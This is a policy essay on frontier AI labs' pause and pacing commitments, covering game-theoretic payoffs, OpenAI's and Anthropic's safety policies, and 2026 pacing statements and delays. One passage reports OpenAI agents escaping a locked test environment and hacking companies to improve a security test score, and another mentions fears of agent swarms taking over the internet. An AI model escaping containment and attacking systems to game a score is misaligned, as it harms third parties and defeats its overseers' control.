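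| AI Futures sequence | That research has stopped across the United States, then that both countries are keeping to a deal | Until talks have clearly failed | China accepts limits and inspections |
| Evidence-triggered pause | The test result, and that training stopped when the model reached the trigger | Until the developer can show that the danger is under control | Rivals adopt the same trigger and stop when they reach it |

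In the W, L, C model, even a small chance that the other developer will answer can justify a short pause. Suppose that two developers are evenly matched and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If an unanswered pause would lower the pausing developer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, it would reduce that developer's expected payoff by 0.08. An answer that led to lasting restraint would raise it by 1.80, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of such an answer is above about 4%. That threshold may be too low, because an answer might bring only a temporary slowdown. If the slowdown lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, the gain would be 0.45, and the chance of an answer would have to be above about 15%. For a longer pause that lowered the chance of winning to 40%, the chance of the same answer would have to be above about 26%.

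The length of a developer's lead limits how long it can wait. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could slow down for a month without losing their lead to China, so the first stage would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. In a reply, StanislavKrym compares scores on a general index of capabilities. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 23 October 2026, and an American model had first beaten its score on 23 April, which implies a gap of about six months between released models. A single American company has less time, because its nearest American rival may be only weeks behind.

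On 6 August 1985, the Soviet Union under Gorbachev stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to join it, while keeping the option to resume if the United States did not. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Although the pause failed to get the United States to stop, Soviet scientists let American researchers set up earthquake-monitoring equipment near the main Soviet test site in 1986, during the pause, which helped to show that inspectors could verify a test ban. An AI company could likewise use an unanswered pause to let outsiders try out their methods of checking, and would then have something to offer when it next asked its rivals to stop.

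The first mover should say in advance what it would accept as an answer. Public agreement isn't enough. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing that development needs to slow down, but that agreement doesn't commit either of them to a particular delay. Even a signed agreement can mislead, as one did in 1972. A rival's delay is also hard to interpret if nobody has asked for one, which is partly why outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's delay in November was an answer to OpenAI's in September.

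## What developers have promised and done

A rival can read a developer's policies and look at its record to judge whether it would hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules about how they would respond to competitors. Such promises, like restraint itself, can be unconditional or depend on what rivals do. They are all *revocable*, because the companies can rewrite them.

### OpenAI's charter and its rule on careless rivals

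OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The promise would typically apply if the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise applies only if a careful rival gets close to building advanced AI before OpenAI does, and it doesn't require the rival to slow down. If OpenAI kept it, the race would lose a competitor when the danger was greatest. But when the leading companies are a few months apart, OpenAI can easily believe that it is as close as anyone and that the promise therefore doesn't apply.

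In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, published a new statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (2026). It doesn't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect OpenAI to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which would be a joint slowdown. The charter was still online two months later, so outsiders can't tell which document OpenAI would follow.

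Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

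The last condition stops two companies with this rule from repeatedly undercutting each other. But if three companies had the rule and a fourth had weak safeguards, all three could still lower their safeguards to just above the fourth's level. The judgement about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but a company that thinks its rival has already created most of the danger will tend to conclude that its own contribution is small.

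### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards at more dangerous levels of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

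Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote containing an exception to this promise, which many people had taken as unconditional. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

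Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

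The unconditional part includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It doesn't include a pause. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
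- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment is a one-company version of Plan C, and the second is a form of conditional cooperation. Neither applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. The second also requires strong evidence about every competitor, so doubt about just one is enough to prevent a delay. Two companies with the same rule could both keep going, because neither has to wait for the other if neither can yet show that its AI is safe.

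If all of its rivals paused, Anthropic would have a clear lead, and under the policy it would have to delay until it could argue that its own model was safe. PrudentBot would instead take advantage of rivals that had stopped.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if other developers were lax. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other developers strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This is like the difference between tit-for-tat and the version that opens with an Unsafe move, but the comparison exaggerates the change because Anthropic didn't remove any safeguard it already had.

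Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. The federal government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. No company could meet the highest security standards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

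The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause. Williams and Freund never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Even if the revised policy was more honest, the change gave rivals a reason to doubt Anthropic's later promises.

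| Promise | Would the company hold back alone? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Yes, to help a careful project that is ahead | Conditional, and absent from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | It would keep its safeguards, but may weaken them if a rival is careless | Conditional |
| Anthropic's policy (2023 to early 2026) | Yes, with an exception for careless rivals | Conditional, though many read it as unconditional |
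| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Yes, but only with a clear lead | Conditional for pauses, unconditional for existing safeguards |

These promises are also easy to revoke. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the company's policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic may publish it on the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions after the February one, the latest from 8 July. A rival relying on the policy might get no warning of a change.

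### From the employees' statement to the second essay

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a security test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

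Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,386 and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asked the US government to support the tools for pacing, but one signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped write the statement and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

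Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that he feared a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

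His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

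Berkowitz recounts that the heads of the other leading American developers responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and in an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman took up a specific step from the essay. ABC News reported that he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

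President Trump opposed a slowdown, and his administration didn't want to lose the country's lead over China. The White House accord that September provided for outside auditors but set no limit on speed. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei therefore got government backing for part of his first step and a small start on the third. The part he had said would require the industry to coordinate on speed made no progress.

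Anthropic carried out its commitment fairly quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. He proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. The speed limit would be the 60-to-90-day wait mentioned earlier, and Anthropic would try the 14-day version. He also announced the pretraining delay, which the company would extend if necessary, according to Lotz.

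### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training. It is much less clear whether either became slower overall.

| Who | What they said | What they did | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities | Moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, let in evaluators, delayed pretraining | Whether pretraining would otherwise have started in November, and what its computers did instead |
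| OpenAI | Agreed with pacing and promised to let in evaluators | Paused training after the July breach, delayed its most powerful models in September, put off going public | How much the delays slowed its research |
| Musk and Hassabis | Endorsed Amodei's essay | Announced no delay of their own in their replies | Whether they changed any internal plans |

The question can't be answered from released models yet, because a delay to pretraining from November to January would affect releases in 2027 at the earliest. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. This affects customers sooner, but delaying a release need not slow the company's research. Chinese developers didn't stop, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro six weeks after the September essay.

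Measured progress is hard to interpret because it was already accelerating. Suppose a company had been advancing by 1 unit a month, planned to speed up to 2, and limited itself to 1.5. It would have cut its planned speed by a quarter, but outsiders would see it moving 50% faster than before. Amodei warned that progress would "still seem fast". To detect the slowdown, someone would have to compare the company's work with its earlier plans. METR's team may be able to do this at Anthropic, if its access covers those plans.

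Forecasting models can estimate the effect of the announced steps, but not whether the companies will carry them out. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

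Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of rapid progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Both results fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Even the 60-day wait in the title would gain only about a third of a year.

Anthropic may have given up a lot even though the effect on safety was small. In his essay, quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. A delay to one training run can hurt a company's next product while its other research continues almost as fast. Such a delay could therefore be a fairly good signal of willingness to hold back but a weak safety measure.

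AI spending shows no sign of slowing. In September, Martin cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Companies commit to data centres long in advance, so a recent change of plan might not appear in such figures. The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait also don't require a company to buy fewer chips. As in Gan's model, a company that keeps buying chips during a pause can move faster afterwards.

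### A search for assurance or a cheap promise

On the more generous reading, the companies are conditional cooperators who want to slow down but need assurance that rivals won't exploit it. Anthropic's February policy fits this reading because it promises to delay when competitors are safe or far behind. Its early move on evaluators also fits, since it might help rivals check that Anthropic has slowed down. OpenAI has also acted, not just made statements, through its training pauses and its decision to stay private for longer.

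A reader of StanislavKrym's post gives a version of Anthropic's reasoning. Stopping alone is a bad bet if a fast project has an 80% chance of going well at Anthropic and a 60% chance at a rival. This holds only if stopping wouldn't make the rival much safer. If the two are equally likely to win, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, so stopping would be better if it raised the rival's chance above 70%.

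A sceptic could say the companies offered to slow down on terms they knew nobody would meet, or on terms that would protect their own position. On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour.

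The timing supports his suspicion. The essay appeared about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when members of Congress wanted to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also found it suspicious that Anthropic's delay would end around the time the new Congress was seated.

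The sceptics' strongest evidence is from February, when Anthropic dropped a pause pledge it had kept for more than two years. The pledge had been easy to keep, but Anthropic expected the higher safeguards to become very burdensome. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals kept going, had "not yet arisen", so it never had to choose between the pledge and its position in the race. A rival might reasonably expect it to drop the 14-day wait as well if the wait became burdensome.

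The charge of protecting incumbents is weaker. Audits and embedded evaluators would burden a small company more, and a shared limit on the pace of development could help the current leaders stay ahead. But Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. A company seeking a monopoly would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows a leader more than its followers.

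Anthropic's delay counts in its favour by Sacks's own test, because it began without a law or an agreement. But the delay was short and came after eleven weeks of public pressure. Another of StanislavKrym's readers thinks Anthropic wouldn't fake a pause now, since it would lose trust for very little gain, but might in the last few months before superintelligence. This is the last-round problem of repeated games, and it means that a company that keeps a small promise early in the race has shown little about what it would do near the end.

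Both readings can also be true at once, since a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and prefer a version that suits it. Rivals care whether the company would slow down when doing so hurt its business, and so far no company has faced a delay long enough to lose the race.

### Investors, competition law and China

The companies name several obstacles to slowing down further, including investors. According to Martin, AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were then preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a long slowdown could hurt far more people than the companies' shareholders.

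OpenAI responded by staying private, which Altman thought would make the safety work easier. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors will accept a short delay, but they might react very differently to a year-long pause.

Competition law complicates agreements between companies. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, because antitrust authorities could treat a deal to delay products as collusion. This helps explain why the companies haven't agreed on a joint limit, but it doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone. In September, Altman told reporters that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Published conditional policies, like Anthropic's appendix, may partly avoid the legal problem, since each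 company can write its own.

China is the most serious obstacle to a long slowdown. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese developers felt a similar need to stop. Amodei lists possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body, and the hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compares this limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side with a deterrent.

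He also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If so, fear of China can't explain why American companies haven't adopted the longer waiting period that Amodei recommends for the law. With a six-month lead over Chinese models, they could all wait 60 days before using a new model for research and probably still be ahead. A company that waited alone would risk falling behind other American companies, and a federal law could remove that risk, while an agreement with Beijing would not.
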